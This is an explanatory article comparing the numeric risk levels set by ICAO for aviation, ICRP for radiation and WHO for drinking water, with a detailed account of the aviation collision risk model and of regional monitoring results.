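# Internationally agreed numeric risk levels in aviation, radiation protection and drinking water

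## Who sets these numbers, and what do they measure?

An internationally agreed risk level is a number, published by an international body, for how much risk from an activity or substance counts as tolerable. Nobody can make air travel, work with radiation or a public water supply free of danger, so the people who plan airspace, license reactors or regulate waterworks need a figure to plan towards, and they have had one for decades. Aviation planners use a collision risk target from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Radiation regulators use the dose limits of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP). The World Health Organization (WHO) bases its drinking-water guidelines for certain chemicals on a cancer risk level. The three bodies are of different kinds, and their numbers measure different things.

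### The three bodies

ICAO is a United Nations agency whose members are states. Fifty-four nations drafted its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention, in 1944, according to ICAO's own history, and ICAO became a specialised agency of the UN in October 1947. Its Assembly now has 193 states and its Council has 36. The collision target appears in technical guidance, well below the level of these diplomatic bodies. ICAO's *Manual on a 300 m (1 000 ft) Vertical Separation Minimum* (2012) leaves the states of each region to agree on the overall figure for their airspace and refers them to the one already used worldwide.

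ICRP's members are individual experts, not governments. An international congress of radiologists set it up in 1928 as the International X-ray and Radium Protection Committee. It is now a charity registered in the United Kingdom and, according to ICRP's *Annual Report 2024*, is funded by contributions from governments, industry, agencies, foundations and individuals. Members are invited to serve four-year terms as independent volunteers. ICRP's *Governance* page gives a total of about 350 members from around 40 countries. A Main Commission approves every report before publication. ICRP leaves regulation to national authorities, but legislation in most countries follows its recommendations closely. It acknowledges that its system of protection rests on value judgements as well as radiation science.

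Like ICAO, WHO is a UN agency with member states, but its drinking-water guidelines do not bind them. WHO describes its role in water quality as promoting health-based regulations to governments, and it has issued guidance on the subject for more than 65 years. *Guidelines for drinking-water quality* (WHO, 2022) advises governments to consider local environmental, social, economic and dietary conditions, and notes that the resulting national standards may "differ appreciably" from WHO's own values. The trade outlet Water Online (2026) reported that a new edition replaced the 2022 edition in June 2026. WHO's list of key updates covers small supplies, safety planning, microbes and some pesticides, but not the cancer risk level.

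### The numbers side by side

Specialists write two of the figures in scientific notation because they are so small. A negative exponent shows how many times to divide 1 by ten, so 10⁻⁵ is 0.00001, or one in 100,000. The number 10⁻⁶ is a tenth of that, and 5 × 10⁻⁹ is five in a billion.

| Body and field | Number | Unit | Person protected | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO, aviation | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | Fatal accidents per aircraft flight hour, from loss of vertical separation | People on board | Planning target, set by regional agreement |
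| ICRP, radiation | 1 mSv a year | Effective dose from regulated, planned sources | Member of the public | Advice; a legal limit in most countries |
| ICRP, radiation | 20 mSv a year, averaged over 5 years | Effective dose at work, with no single year above 50 mSv | Worker | Advice; a legal limit in most countries |
| WHO, drinking-water | 10⁻⁵ | Excess lifetime cancer risk from one chemical, as an upper bound | Consumer who drinks the water for 70 years | Non-binding; states may choose another level |

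The aviation figure is a target level of safety (TLS), the highest estimated rate of fatal accidents from loss of aircraft separation that planners accept when they design airspace. The figure in the table applies between roughly 29,000 and 41,000 feet, where aircraft are separated vertically by 1,000 feet. It covers loss of that vertical separation from any cause, such as a faulty altimeter, a controller's mistake or turbulence. It doesn't cover engine failures, bad landings, or collisions caused by loss of sideways or along-track spacing. Other ICAO guidance, on the spacing of parallel routes, recommends 5 × 10⁻⁹ "per dimension", which means a separate allowance of that size for vertical, sideways and along-track spacing. If all three were at their target, the total would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁸.

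ICAO counts one collision as two accidents because two aircraft are lost. Five accidents per billion flight hours therefore equals 2.5 collisions per billion flight hours, or one collision per 400 million flight hours.

Radiation protection has no comparable count of accidents. Its numbers are doses, and the millisievert (mSv) is a thousandth of a sievert, the unit of radiation dose weighted for expected harm to the body. *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007) define the quantity in two steps. For each organ T, one takes the energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue from each type of radiation R, written D, and multiplies it by a weight w for the harmfulness of that type. One then multiplies each organ's result by a second weight, for that organ's share of the total harm, and adds up the organs:

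E = Σ_T w_T · Σ_R w_R · D_T,R

The organ weights sum to one, so the effective dose, E, is a single figure for the whole body even when the radiation reached only the lungs or the thyroid. ICRP calculates it for a "Reference Person", an idealised average of a man and a woman, not for any particular individual.

A dose limit is the maximum dose a person may receive in a year from all regulated, planned sources combined. According to ICRPaedia's *Dose limits*, an online summary of ICRP's recommendations, the limit excludes natural background radiation and patients' medical exposure. A cap on medical exposure might force a doctor to use too little radiation for a diagnosis or a cure. In an emergency, or where contamination already exists, ICRP instead uses reference levels, which are doses for planning protection and are not limits.

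For most chemicals, toxicologists assume there is a dose below which no harm occurs, and WHO starts from that dose. It uses the 10⁻⁵ risk level for chemicals assumed to have no such dose, mostly those that cause cancer by damaging DNA. For these, WHO normally sets the guideline value, the concentration it recommends as a basis for national standards, where a mathematical model gives an upper-bound excess lifetime cancer risk of 10⁻⁵. This means one additional case of cancer for every 100,000 people who drink such water for 70 years. A government that prefers 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁶ can multiply or divide the guideline value by ten, respectively.

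### Why the numbers resist comparison

All three levels can be converted to a risk over 70 years, though comparing the results may not show which field is strictest. If a passenger spends 100 hours a year for 70 years in airspace that exactly meets the target, the chance of being in a fatal accident from lost vertical separation is 7,000 × 5 × 10⁻⁹, or 3.5 in 100,000. For radiation, ICRP estimates the combined harm from cancer and heritable disease at around 5% per sievert, assuming that harm rises in proportion to dose. One millisievert, the annual public limit, then carries a risk of about 5 in 100,000, and 70 years at that limit about 350 in 100,000. WHO's level for drinking water is 1 in 100,000 over the same period, so by this calculation the radiation limit allows about 350 times as much risk as the water guideline.

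The calculation does not support the conclusion, because it treats quantities that differ in almost every respect as if they were the same. The aviation figure is a rate per hour of activity, so it must be multiplied by a person's hours to give a personal risk. At ten hours a year, the passenger's result falls to a tenth, and a pilot's would be many times higher, even though the safety of the airspace has not changed.

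The dose figure is a proxy for risk. ICRP's 5% per sievert is an estimate for a representative population, averaged over both sexes and over age at exposure. It measures "detriment", a composite that includes fatal cancers, non-fatal cancers weighted by severity, heritable disease and years of life lost. The 350 in 100,000 above is therefore not the probability that any real person gets cancer. ICRP recommends effective dose for planning and for checking compliance with the limits, and advises against using it for detailed investigations of what happened to a particular person.

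WHO's number is a deliberately pessimistic modelled probability. The models extrapolate in a straight line from very high doses in laboratory animals to very low doses in people, and they usually leave out the body's ability to detoxify chemicals or repair DNA. WHO calls the result "the maximum potential risk", thinks the true risk is very probably lower, and does not rule out that it is close to zero. Nobody can check the estimate by experiment. Comparing this upper bound with ICRP's averaged estimate means comparing a worst case with something closer to a middle estimate.

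The three also add up exposures differently. A dose limit applies to the sum of a person's exposure from all regulated sources. WHO calculates each guideline value for a single substance, so water with ten such carcinogens, each at its guideline value, could carry ten times the nominal risk if their effects simply added up. WHO considers that case unlikely, since most contaminants are not continuously present at or near their guideline values. Still, a good part of the apparent gap between 350 and 1 arises because the dose limit covers a person's total exposure, while the guideline value covers only one substance.

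### Whose risk, and how firm a line?

Individual risk is the chance that a given person is harmed, such as the chance that a particular commuter dies on the road this year. Societal risk is the chance that many people are harmed in one event, such as a fire in a full theatre. Two situations can have the same individual risk but different societal risks. If a thousand people each have a one-in-a-million chance of dying each year, the expected number of deaths is one every thousand years, whether they die in separate accidents or all together in one accident that happens once in a million years. Most people and most governments regard these two situations very differently.

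The dose limits and the cancer risk level both concern individual risk. ICRP warns against multiplying trivial doses by large populations to obtain a number of cancer deaths, and WHO says that its 10⁻⁵ level does not equal the number of cases a chemical will cause. The aviation target, the TLS, is harder to classify as individual or societal. A mid-air collision is a societal event, but the TLS is a rate of accidents, not deaths, so a collision between two small business jets counts the same as one between two full airliners. The number of accidents it permits also doubles when traffic doubles. None of the three numbers therefore limits how many people may die at once.

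The numbers also differ in what happens when they are exceeded. A limit is a value that nobody may exceed, even if no harm results. ICRP's dose limits work this way, and ICRPaedia notes that exceeding one breaches regulations in most countries. The TLS is a target, a value to aim at, so exceeding it is not an offence. When the estimated risk in a region rises above the TLS, ICAO expects the regional planning group to identify the causes and take remedial action until the risk is back at or below the target.

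WHO's guideline values are benchmarks that fit neither description very well. A state usually turns them into maximum allowable concentrations in its national standards, which makes them limits in that country. WHO holds that moderate, short-term exposure above the guideline value for one of these carcinogens does not significantly affect the risk. It also asks suppliers not to let concentrations rise to the guideline value just because they are currently below it.

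The last distinction is between tolerable and negligible risk. A tolerable risk is one people put up with for some benefit, expecting someone to keep it under control, as they do with driving to work. A negligible risk is so small that nobody needs to do anything about it, like the chance of a meteorite coming through the roof. ICRP's limits mark the upper end of tolerable risk. Together with optimisation, the duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, they serve to avoid a risk that "would be considered intolerable". That duty still applies below the limit, which would make little sense if every dose under 1 mSv were negligible. WHO's guideline values are nearer to negligible risk, since each normally represents a concentration without "any significant risk to health" over a lifetime of drinking the water.

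The documents use these terms less consistently than the definitions suggest. WHO refers to a "tolerable" daily intake of a contaminant and avoids "acceptable", because contaminants serve no purpose in the water and the word should signal permission without approval. ICAO does not make this distinction. Its manual describes risk evaluation in terms of the "maximum tolerable value for a safe system", and in the next sentence defines the TLS as the level of risk "deemed acceptable".

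## How did aviation arrive at five fatal accidents per billion flight hours?

The target grew out of a dispute in the 1960s over how close together jets could fly across the North Atlantic. Radar did not reach the middle of the ocean, so crews reported their positions by radio. Controllers gave each aircraft a track, a height and a time, and left wide gaps because nobody knew the winds or the aircraft's exact positions well. These gaps were expensive because fewer aircraft could fly their best route and height. The dispute led to a confrontation between airline owners, who wanted to keep costs down, and pilots, who wanted more safety, according to Machol's *An Aircraft Collision Model* (1975). *An A.T.C. Survey of North Atlantic Navigation Problems*, a paper from an airline industry conference, concluded that the separation standards could not safely change yet, but that navigation should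 improve enough to allow tracks 90 nautical miles (167 km) apart.

Practice over land offered little help. FAA/EUROCONTROL's *A Concept Paper for Separation Safety Modeling* (1998), a joint work of the American aviation regulator and the European air traffic organisation, finds hardly any reasoning behind the three-mile and five-mile separations that controllers use with radar. In the mid-1940s the American air forces chose three miles mainly to keep two blips from merging on the screen. The civil figure was a compromise between the smaller distance that controllers suggested and the larger one that pilots suggested.

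The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a British government research centre, provided a way to settle the dispute. *Analysis of Long-Range Air Traffic Systems* (Reich, 1966) set out a collision risk model, a formula for calculating the expected rate of collisions from measured navigation errors, traffic density and aircraft size. The two sides could now estimate how many collisions per flying hour a given spacing would produce, instead of arguing about whether it was safe. They then needed a second number to compare that rate with, which became the TLS.

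### Reich's model, term by term

Reich's model replaces each aircraft with a rectangular box. Two aircraft collide when their boxes overlap in all three directions at once: along the track, sideways and vertically. For aircraft at the same height on neighbouring parallel tracks, the expected number of fatal accidents per flight hour is

N = P_y(S_y) · P_z(0) · (λ_x / S_x) · { E_same · [ΔV/2λ_x + v_y/2λ_y + v_z/2λ_z] + E_opp · [2V/2λ_x + v_y/2λ_y + v_z/2λ_z] }

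The table defines the terms and gives the values that BOBASMA (2024) used for traffic in 2023. BOBASMA is an Indian body that monitors horizontal separation over the Bay of Bengal, the Arabian Sea and part of the Indian Ocean. Tracks there are at least 50 nautical miles apart.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| S_y | Planned distance between neighbouring tracks | 50 nautical miles |
| P_y(S_y) | Probability that two aircraft on neighbouring tracks overlap sideways | 3.98521 × 10⁻⁸ |
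| P_z(0) | Probability that two aircraft assigned the same height overlap vertically | 0.538 |
| λ_x, λ_y, λ_z | Length, wingspan and height of an aircraft | 0.04117, 0.04309 and 0.01301 nautical miles |
| S_x | Half the length of track in which analysts count neighbouring aircraft | 50 nautical miles |
| E_same | Occupancy: average number of neighbours flying the same way | 0.07237 |
| E_opp | Occupancy for neighbours flying the opposite way | 0 |
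| ΔV | Average difference in speed between aircraft flying the same way | 25 knots |
| V | Average speed of an aircraft | Not needed, as E_opp is 0 |
| v_y | Relative sideways speed once the aircraft have lost their separation | 75 knots |
| v_z | Relative vertical speed | 1.5 knots |

Everything outside the square brackets describes a share of time. An aircraft has on average E_same neighbours somewhere in a stretch of track 2S_x long, and the two boxes overlap lengthwise only while their centres are within λ_x of each other. The chance of lengthwise overlap at a given moment is therefore E_same · λ_x/S_x. Multiplying by the sideways and vertical probabilities gives the fraction of flight time during which an aircraft overlaps with a neighbour in all three directions. For the Indian Ocean case this is

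3.98521 × 10⁻⁸ × 0.538 × (0.04117 / 50) × 0.07237 = 1.278 × 10⁻¹²

The square brackets convert that share of time into a number of events. If overlaps take up a known fraction of all flying time, the number of overlaps per hour is that fraction divided by the average length of one overlap. Two boxes that pass at 25 knots stay level with each other for about 12 seconds, since they must cover two aircraft lengths. Sideways, at 75 knots, the overlap lasts about 4 seconds, and vertically about a minute. The model adds the reciprocals of the three durations because one box can enter the other through its ends, its sides or its top and bottom:

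304 + 870 + 58 = 1,232 per hour

Multiplying 1.278 × 10⁻¹² by 1,232 gives 1.57 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour, a little under a third of the target of 5 × 10⁻⁹. Occupancy counts each pair of neighbouring aircraft twice, once for each aircraft, so the result already follows ICAO's convention of counting a collision as two accidents. BOBASMA estimates about 577,000 flight hours a year in this airspace. At the calculated rate, loss of sideways separation would cause a collision there about once every 2,200 years, compared with about once every 700 years at the target rate.

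If aircraft fly at 480 knots, each opposite-direction neighbour adds about ten times as much risk as a neighbour going the same way. Two aircraft that meet head-on close at 960 knots, which raises the first term in the bracket from about 300 to more than 11,000.

Researchers studied traffic density separately. *Study of Traffic Packing over the North Atlantic* (Sheil, 1977) used 1973 traffic data to relate occupancy to the number of flights in a day, updating earlier work on 1967 data.

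### How far to trust the answer

The hardest input to estimate is P_y(50), the chance that two aircraft drift far enough off course to close a 50-mile gap between them. This is too rare to measure directly, so BOBASMA combines two curves. The first describes ordinary navigation errors and assumes that aircraft stay within 10 nautical miles of their track 95% of the time. The second describes gross errors. Controllers had reported four large sideways deviations in about 642,000 flights, or about 0.6 per 100,000. BOBASMA used the upper confidence limit of 1.6 per 100,000 instead of this observed rate.

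Working through these formulas shows that about four-fifths of the overlap probability comes from the first curve, extended far beyond the distances at which ordinary errors occur. The estimated risk therefore depends more on the assumed shape of the curve than on the reported deviations. Consistent with this, BOBASMA's own sensitivity test found that increasing the number of reported deviations from four to 24 raised the estimated risk only from 1.57 × 10⁻⁹ to 2.39 × 10⁻⁹.

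Other inputs are conservative. BOBASMA assumes an aircraft as long as a Boeing 747-8 and as wide and tall as an Airbus A380, although many of the flights were by much smaller jets. For the probability that two aircraft assigned to the same height overlap vertically, it uses 0.538, a value from earlier assessments. A standard calculation gives 0.423 but leaves out altimeter faults and large height deviations. The probability rises as aircraft hold their assigned height more precisely, so good height-keeping makes a sideways error more dangerous.

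The model also assumes that nobody intervenes, so pilots never look out of the window and controllers never notice that an aircraft is off its track. Mitici and Blom's *Mathematical Models for Air Traffic Conflict and Collision Probability Estimation* (2018) adds that the model can count several overlaps between the same pair of aircraft, which makes its result an upper bound on the collision risk. It also reports that a new airspace design must meet ICAO's target without counting the benefit of TCAS, the onboard system that warns crews of nearby traffic and tells them to climb or descend. The true risk should therefore be well below the calculated one.

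This holds only if the deviations of two aircraft are independent, as Reich's formula assumes. That assumption is reasonable for instrument errors but much less so when a controller gives two crews conflicting instructions. BOBASMA's summary for 2023 attributes all four reported deviations to human errors in handing aircraft from one control unit to another.

### From landing accidents to a share for collisions

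The idea of a target level of safety is older than Reich's model and came from work on automatic landing, not collisions. In the late 1950s the British Air Registration Board, which certified aircraft in the United Kingdom, had to decide whether airliners could land automatically in fog. According to FAA/EUROCONTROL, the Board studied nearly twenty landing accidents and found a rate of about one per million landings. It then asked for an automatic system that would fail no more than once in ten million landings, a tenfold improvement, and pessimistically assumed that every failure would be fatal.

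The Board knew that such an analysis had little value as a statement of absolute safety. It used the figure to compare alternative designs and to make sure a new system was no worse than the old one. The Board's method of multiplying a past accident rate by an assumed improvement became the usual way to set a target.

In 1975, ICAO's specialists on aircraft spacing, the Review of the General Concept of Separation Panel, compared the risk of flying with the everyday risk of death. They found that people in the healthiest age groups in the United Kingdom died at a rate of six per ten million hours lived. Between 1965 and 1973, there were 10.5 fatal accidents per ten million flying hours. If a fatal accident kills everyone on board, the accident rate equals each passenger's risk of dying per hour in the air, which was therefore nearly twice the death rate in those age groups.

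In a wider study, several countries also considered death rates from factories, railways and roads. They put an appropriate target at one to six fatal accidents per ten million flying hours (1 × 10⁻⁷ to 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour), to be divided among mechanical failure, mid-air collisions and other causes.

That range must be divided twice to give a target for one kind of collision. If, for illustration, collisions get a tenth of the total, and vertical, sideways and along-track separation each get a third of that tenth, the range for each dimension becomes about 3 × 10⁻⁹ to 2 × 10⁻⁸, with 5 × 10⁻⁹ near the strict end. The choice of a tenth does not follow from the accident record. EUROCONTROL's *Examples of Derivation of Safety Targets for NAV Application*, a draft method for setting targets, counts 129 fatal accidents to large Western commercial jets from 1990 to 2002, only three of which were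 mid-air collisions. A share based on that history would be about 2%.

### The vertical target: 2.5, then 5

The figure of 5 × 10⁻⁹ for vertical separation has a more detailed history, which ICAO gives in its manual on the subject. Altimeters measure air pressure and become less accurate with height, so in 1960 the required vertical gap doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 feet for aircraft above roughly 29,000 feet. That boundary reflected how high the aircraft of the time could fly, rather than a study of altimeters.

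As jets climbed higher, the 2,000-foot rule halved the number of levels available where they flew most efficiently. Several attempts to go back to 1,000 feet failed, mostly because there was no clear method for assessing the risk. The fuel shortages of the mid-1970s made the question urgent, and in 1980 the panel urged states to pay for the necessary research. Canada, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United States and four European states began their studies in 1982.

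Most studies set their target in the traditional way, by projecting worldwide accident data forward to about the year 2000, allowing for improvement, and dividing the resulting risk budget until they had a figure for vertical collisions. Others started from the time between collisions and adjusted the target until the interval seemed long enough. The targets ranged from 1 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 × 10⁻⁹, and from that range the experts agreed on 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour. ICAO's manual contains no calculation that leads to this particular value, and it was probably negotiated within a range that the data could not narrow further.

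With this figure the panel concluded in December 1988 that 1,000 feet was technically feasible. The target then became a specification for equipment. The panel assumed busy future airspace in which an aircraft passes 2.5 others per hour, flying the opposite way on the same route at the next level up or down. It also assumed that navigation errors would leave the two aircraft exactly in line, sideways, in 5.8% of those passes. This gives 2.5 × 0.058 = 0.145 dangerous passes per flight hour. The remaining unknown is the chance that two aircraft lose the whole 1,000 feet between them, which the specification caps at 1.7 × 10⁻⁸:

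0.145 × 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ = 2.5 × 10⁻⁹

The cap of 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ led to limits on height errors across the whole fleet. For example, fewer than two errors in a thousand may exceed 300 feet, and fewer than 3.5 in a million may exceed 500 feet. Manufacturers and regulators turned these proportions into standards for altimeters and autopilots. Regions may allow denser traffic if navigation is less precise, but they may never exceed the cap. More precise navigation again raises the risk, because it puts aircraft directly above one another more often.

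The figure of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ covered only technical risk, the risk from errors in the aircraft's height-keeping equipment. It left out the risks from controllers clearing an aircraft to the wrong level, crews misunderstanding an instruction, turbulence and emergency descents. At first, ICAO only advised regional planners to ensure that these risks did not grow.

The North Atlantic was the first region to adopt the reduced separation, on 27 March 1997. Experience with operational errors had convinced its planners that these deserved at least as much attention as technical ones, so they kept the technical target and added a second target of 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour for loss of vertical separation from any cause. The second target is twice the first, but the manual does not reserve the other half for human error. If the equipment performs better than required, the risk from operational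 errors can be correspondingly higher without the overall risk exceeding the target.

ICAO later treated the North Atlantic figure as the overall objective for reduced vertical separation worldwide. Since each dimension has its own allowance, the risk in each can meet the target even where the combined risk exceeds 5 × 10⁻⁹. In the Indian Ocean case above, BOBASMA estimated the along-track risk at 4.59 × 10⁻⁹. Both this and the sideways risk met the target, although they add up to 6.16 × 10⁻⁹.

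### Two figures that are easy to confuse with it

Aircraft designers work with a different number, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Airworthiness guidance for large aeroplanes sets this as the maximum average probability of any single catastrophic failure condition, such as the loss of all flight controls. The reasoning resembles the Air Registration Board's. Regulators estimated from past experience that serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, which left 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each a hundredth of that allowance, or 10⁻⁹.

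The engineers' figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour applies to one failure condition in one design, whereas the collision target of 5 × 10⁻⁹ covers all collisions from lost vertical separation. The two are therefore not directly comparable, although the collision target is five times higher. A hundred failure conditions at 10⁻⁹ each add up to 10⁻⁷, which is twenty times the collision target.

Europe's figure of 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour applies to accidents that air traffic management directly causes, whether in the air or on a runway. It is close to the sum of the three dimensions, 3 × 5 × 10⁻⁹, but has a different origin. Spriggs (2017), who worked for the British air traffic service NATS, describes that origin in *A different Historical Question*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, writing from memory after having lost the references. By Spriggs's account, an analyst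 took a selection of accidents to Western-built airliners, applied an improvement factor and arrived at 2.31 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight. By convention, an average flight lasted 1.5 hours, which gives 1.54 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour, and somebody rounded this up to 1.55 × 10⁻⁸.

Spriggs wanted the references because another industry's standard gave the average flight time as 89.4 minutes, a result obtained by reversing the calculation and treating both rounded figures as exact.

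EUROCONTROL also found the European target awkward because project teams could not agree on where air traffic management ends and the cockpit begins, and so could not tell which accidents counted against the target. The draft method would set separate targets for each type of accident and phase of flight, covering all causes, with the air traffic share worked out afterwards. The illustrative result for that share was 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, higher than the official target but of the same order of magnitude.

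### Brooker's criticism

Brooker (2004), in *Consistent and up-to-date aviation safety targets*, objected that many of these targets were decades old, had not been updated as flying became much safer, and did not aim at any particular future year. He also found them inconsistent with one another. Inconsistency matters because targets influence spending. If one type of accident has a strict target and another a lax one, an air traffic service may spend heavily on preventing the first when the same money would save more lives if spent on the second.

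Brooker thought a consistent and current set of targets was feasible, but that some of them would have to become significantly more demanding. Under EUROCONTROL's draft method, time alone makes targets more demanding, because the method aims to keep the number of accidents from rising as traffic grows. If traffic doubles, the permitted rate per flight hour must be halved, since a fixed rate would permit twice as many accidents.

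One part of the criticism does not apply to the vertical target, because the studies behind its technical half were aimed at a particular time, about the year 2000. But ICAO kept 5 × 10⁻⁹ in the 2012 edition of its manual, and BOBASMA still applied that value to traffic in 2023.

There are reasons to keep the number unchanged. A fixed target lets planners compare regions and years, which was the use the Air Registration Board trusted most. A stricter figure would also require more from the models than they may be able to provide. In *Air traffic management accident risk, part 1*, Brooker (2005) asks when future accident risk can be modelled precisely enough, and how to assure safety when it cannot. He had already accepted in the earlier paper that, for loosely coupled parts of aviation, a TLS may be a worse tool than the risk assessment used by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health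 and Safety Executive.

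## How can anyone check a risk that small?

The obvious way to check an accident rate is to count accidents, but at five per billion flight hours this would take far too long. If accidents happen independently at a rate r, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). That chance falls to 5% when rT is about 3, so after T hours without an accident one can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/T. Bringing this upper bound down to the target requires

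T = 3 / (5 × 10⁻⁹) = 600 million flight hours

without an accident in the airspace concerned. China RMA (2025), the agency that monitors vertical collision risk over mainland China, estimates that aircraft flew 2.88 million hours in 2024 in the part of that airspace where 1,000-foot separation applies. At that pace the test would last 208 years. The whole Asia-Pacific region, with nearly 16 million hours in 2025, would need 38 years, and by then airlines would have replaced most of the aircraft.

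Strictly, the requirement is 1.2 billion hours rather than 600 million, because each collision counts as two accidents and the target therefore permits only 2.5 collisions per billion hours. A shorter record without collisions proves little, because even if the risk over China were ten times the target, a collision would happen only about once in 14 years.

### What the agencies measure instead

Regional monitoring agencies (RMAs) therefore work from events that are common enough to count, such as altimeter errors and aircraft flying at the wrong height. An RMA estimates the vertical collision risk in a region's airspace and tracks which aircraft have approval to fly there. The agency for much of the Pacific, PARMO, is part of a technical centre of the FAA, the American aviation regulator. Australia's agency, AAMA, also covers Indonesia, Papua New Guinea and several island states.

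AAMA's seminar presentation *RVSM vertical safety assessment* (2026) lists three inputs to the yearly calculation for the 1,000-foot rule (the "reduced vertical separation minimum"): measurements of how well aircraft hold their height, a sample of each December's traffic, and reports of large height deviations.

The measurements are necessary because the crew and the controller rely on the same altimeter reading, so neither can see an error in it. The agencies compare that reading with the aircraft's true height, obtained from satellite positioning or ground stations. They measure only a sample of most fleets. *Outcomes of RASMAG-MAWG and RMACG Meetings* (2026), by MAAR, the agency for much of South and South-East Asia, gives the rules. For common aircraft types with a good record, an operator must have two aircraft of each type group measured every two years or 1,000 flight hours, whichever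 is longer. The operator must have 60% of the fleet measured for types with little data, and every aircraft measured if there is no type-wide approval.

Between 2016 and 2026, PARMO and its North American counterpart found 278 aircraft with large altimeter errors, a growing share of them private and business aircraft. Some states are far behind on the required measurements. In April 2026, for example, Indian operators had yet to complete 48% of theirs.

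A large height deviation is a reported event in which an aircraft is, in practice, 300 feet or more above or below its expected height. In one of AAMA's training examples, a control centre tells the next centre to expect an aircraft at 31,000 feet. The aircraft arrives 41 minutes later at 33,000 feet, because the first centre assigned it a new level and didn't pass on the change. An alert warns the receiving controller, who calls the first centre a minute later. No other aircraft is in the way, but the controller could have put one at 33,000 feet without knowing of any conflict.

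A panel called a scrutiny group, ideally with both controllers and mathematicians on it, reads each report. It decides how many minutes the aircraft spent at a level that nobody was keeping clear for it, and how many levels it crossed without protection. The agency then calculates the operational risk, the part that comes from such errors:

R = (I_s · t_s + I_o · t_o + I_ls · n_s + I_lo · n_o) / T

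Here t_s and t_o are the minutes spent at a wrong level among traffic flying the same way and the opposite way, and n_s and n_o are the levels crossed in each case. Each I is the collision risk that one such minute or crossing adds, and T is the year's flight hours. The collision risk model gives the technical risk, which is the risk from errors in height-keeping equipment. The agency adds the two risks and compares the sum with the target.

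### From 190 events to one figure

China RMA's report for 2024 shows how much of the raw data is excluded during the analysis. The agency counted 190 deviations in Chinese airspace. Half of them, 95, were classed as "other", mostly because the onboard collision warning system, TCAS, had failed in flight, which Chinese rules treated as a loss of the capability needed for reduced separation. Turbulence caused another 55.

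China RMA assigned 66 of the events to technical risk, mainly turbulence and manoeuvres in response to TCAS warnings, and the remaining 124 to operational risk. Only 17 of those 124 affected the result, because a TCAS failure does not stop an aircraft from holding its height and controllers caught every hand-over error before the aircraft reached the transfer point. The 17 included four crews who did not climb or descend as instructed and six who misused or misread their equipment. Altogether, the operational events involved at most 16 minutes at a wrong level and 20 levels crossed without clearance. From these figures, China RMA calculated an operational risk of 0.42 fatal accidents per billion flight hours.

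For technical risk, the most important input is the probability that two aircraft lose the entire 1,000 feet between them. China RMA uses 5.6 × 10⁻⁹, a third of the cap in ICAO's equipment specification. Putting the agency's published values into Reich's formula gives about 0.07 accidents per billion hours for aircraft on the same route, 93% of it from aircraft flying in opposite directions. Crossing routes presumably supply most of the remainder of the agency's figure of 0.10. The total is

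0.10 + 0.42 = 0.52 fatal accidents per billion flight hours,

about a tenth of the target.

Some of the inputs are old or borrowed. The probability of losing 1,000 feet of vertical separation comes from radar data that three Chinese control areas recorded in August 2008, and other values come from assessments of the South China Sea and the North Atlantic. This probably doesn't change the conclusion, because the technical risk would have to be 25 times higher to reach its own limit of 2.5.

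The number of reports is a poor measure of the risk. In 2025 China stopped counting failures of TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, as deviations, and China RMA expected far fewer reports, but the count rose to 251. That included 100 for turbulence, and the chair of the regional group asked whether all of those had reached 300 feet.

### Where the estimate exceeds the target

The agencies present their results each year to an ICAO advisory group. ICAO's *Report of the Thirty-First Meeting of the Regional Airspace Safety Monitoring Advisory* (2026) gives these figures for 2025, in fatal accidents per billion flight hours, against a target of 5:

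| Airspace | Flight hours (millions) | Technical risk | Operational risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2.34 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| South Asia and Indian Ocean | 3.12 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 1.14 |
| South-East Asia | 5.64 | 1.36 | 0.46 | 1.82 |
| Indonesia | 0.85 | 0.15 | 2.03 | 2.17 |
| Australia and neighbours | 1.35 | 0.10 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Japan | 1.88 | 0.35 | 2.86 | 3.21 |
| Pacific | 1.96 | 0.09 | 7.96 | 8.05 |

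The Pacific exceeded the target by 61%, almost entirely because of operational errors. Within it, the risk for the traffic stream between Hawaii and the North American mainland was 6.4, down from 15.1 in 2024, when it was three times the target. PARMO's *Central East Pacific Traffic Flow Assessment* (2020) explains that the group designated this stream a "hot spot" after several long deviations in 2018. In 2025, 37 of the stream's 42 deviations occurred because a control centre changed an aircraft's details after agreeing the hand-over and told the next centre late or not at all. The stream had 40 deviations in 2024, but those in 2025 lasted half as long in total, so the risk fell even though the count rose.

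Whether an airspace exceeds the target also depends on where the agencies draw its boundaries. ICAO combines the Pacific and Japan into one reporting area, where the risk came to 5.67, just over the target. Averaging that area with the rest of the Asia-Pacific region, weighted by flight hours, gives about 2.6, roughly half the target.

The Pacific results led to technical fixes and training. Controllers have a tool that shows conflicts caused by wrong hand-over information, though they must start each check manually. Honolulu's control centre is testing a new automation system, which is due to be in full use in 2027. After a technical fault in a hand-over left one aircraft's deviation uncorrected for 64 minutes, engineers changed the software and controllers took refresher training.

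Hand-overs are the main problem across the region, and the remedies have had mixed results. ICAO's *2025 Asia Pacific Consolidated Safety Report* (2026) shows that deviations between Mumbai and Muscat fell from 132 to 52 in a year, and their risk from 1.09 to 0.04, after satellites improved surveillance on the Indian side. The risk between Manila and the Indonesian centre at Ujung Pandang rose from 0.06 to 0.13 in 2025, even though an automatic data link has operated there since 2020. A hot spot is removed from the list only if it stays below every threshold for two consecutive years and the states involved show that their remedies work.

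None of these responses brought back the old 2,000-foot separation. Risk in the combined Pacific area was above the target every year from 2016 to 2019 and again in 2025, and aircraft there still fly 1,000 feet apart. It is unclear whether any region has ever withdrawn the reduced separation because it missed the target.

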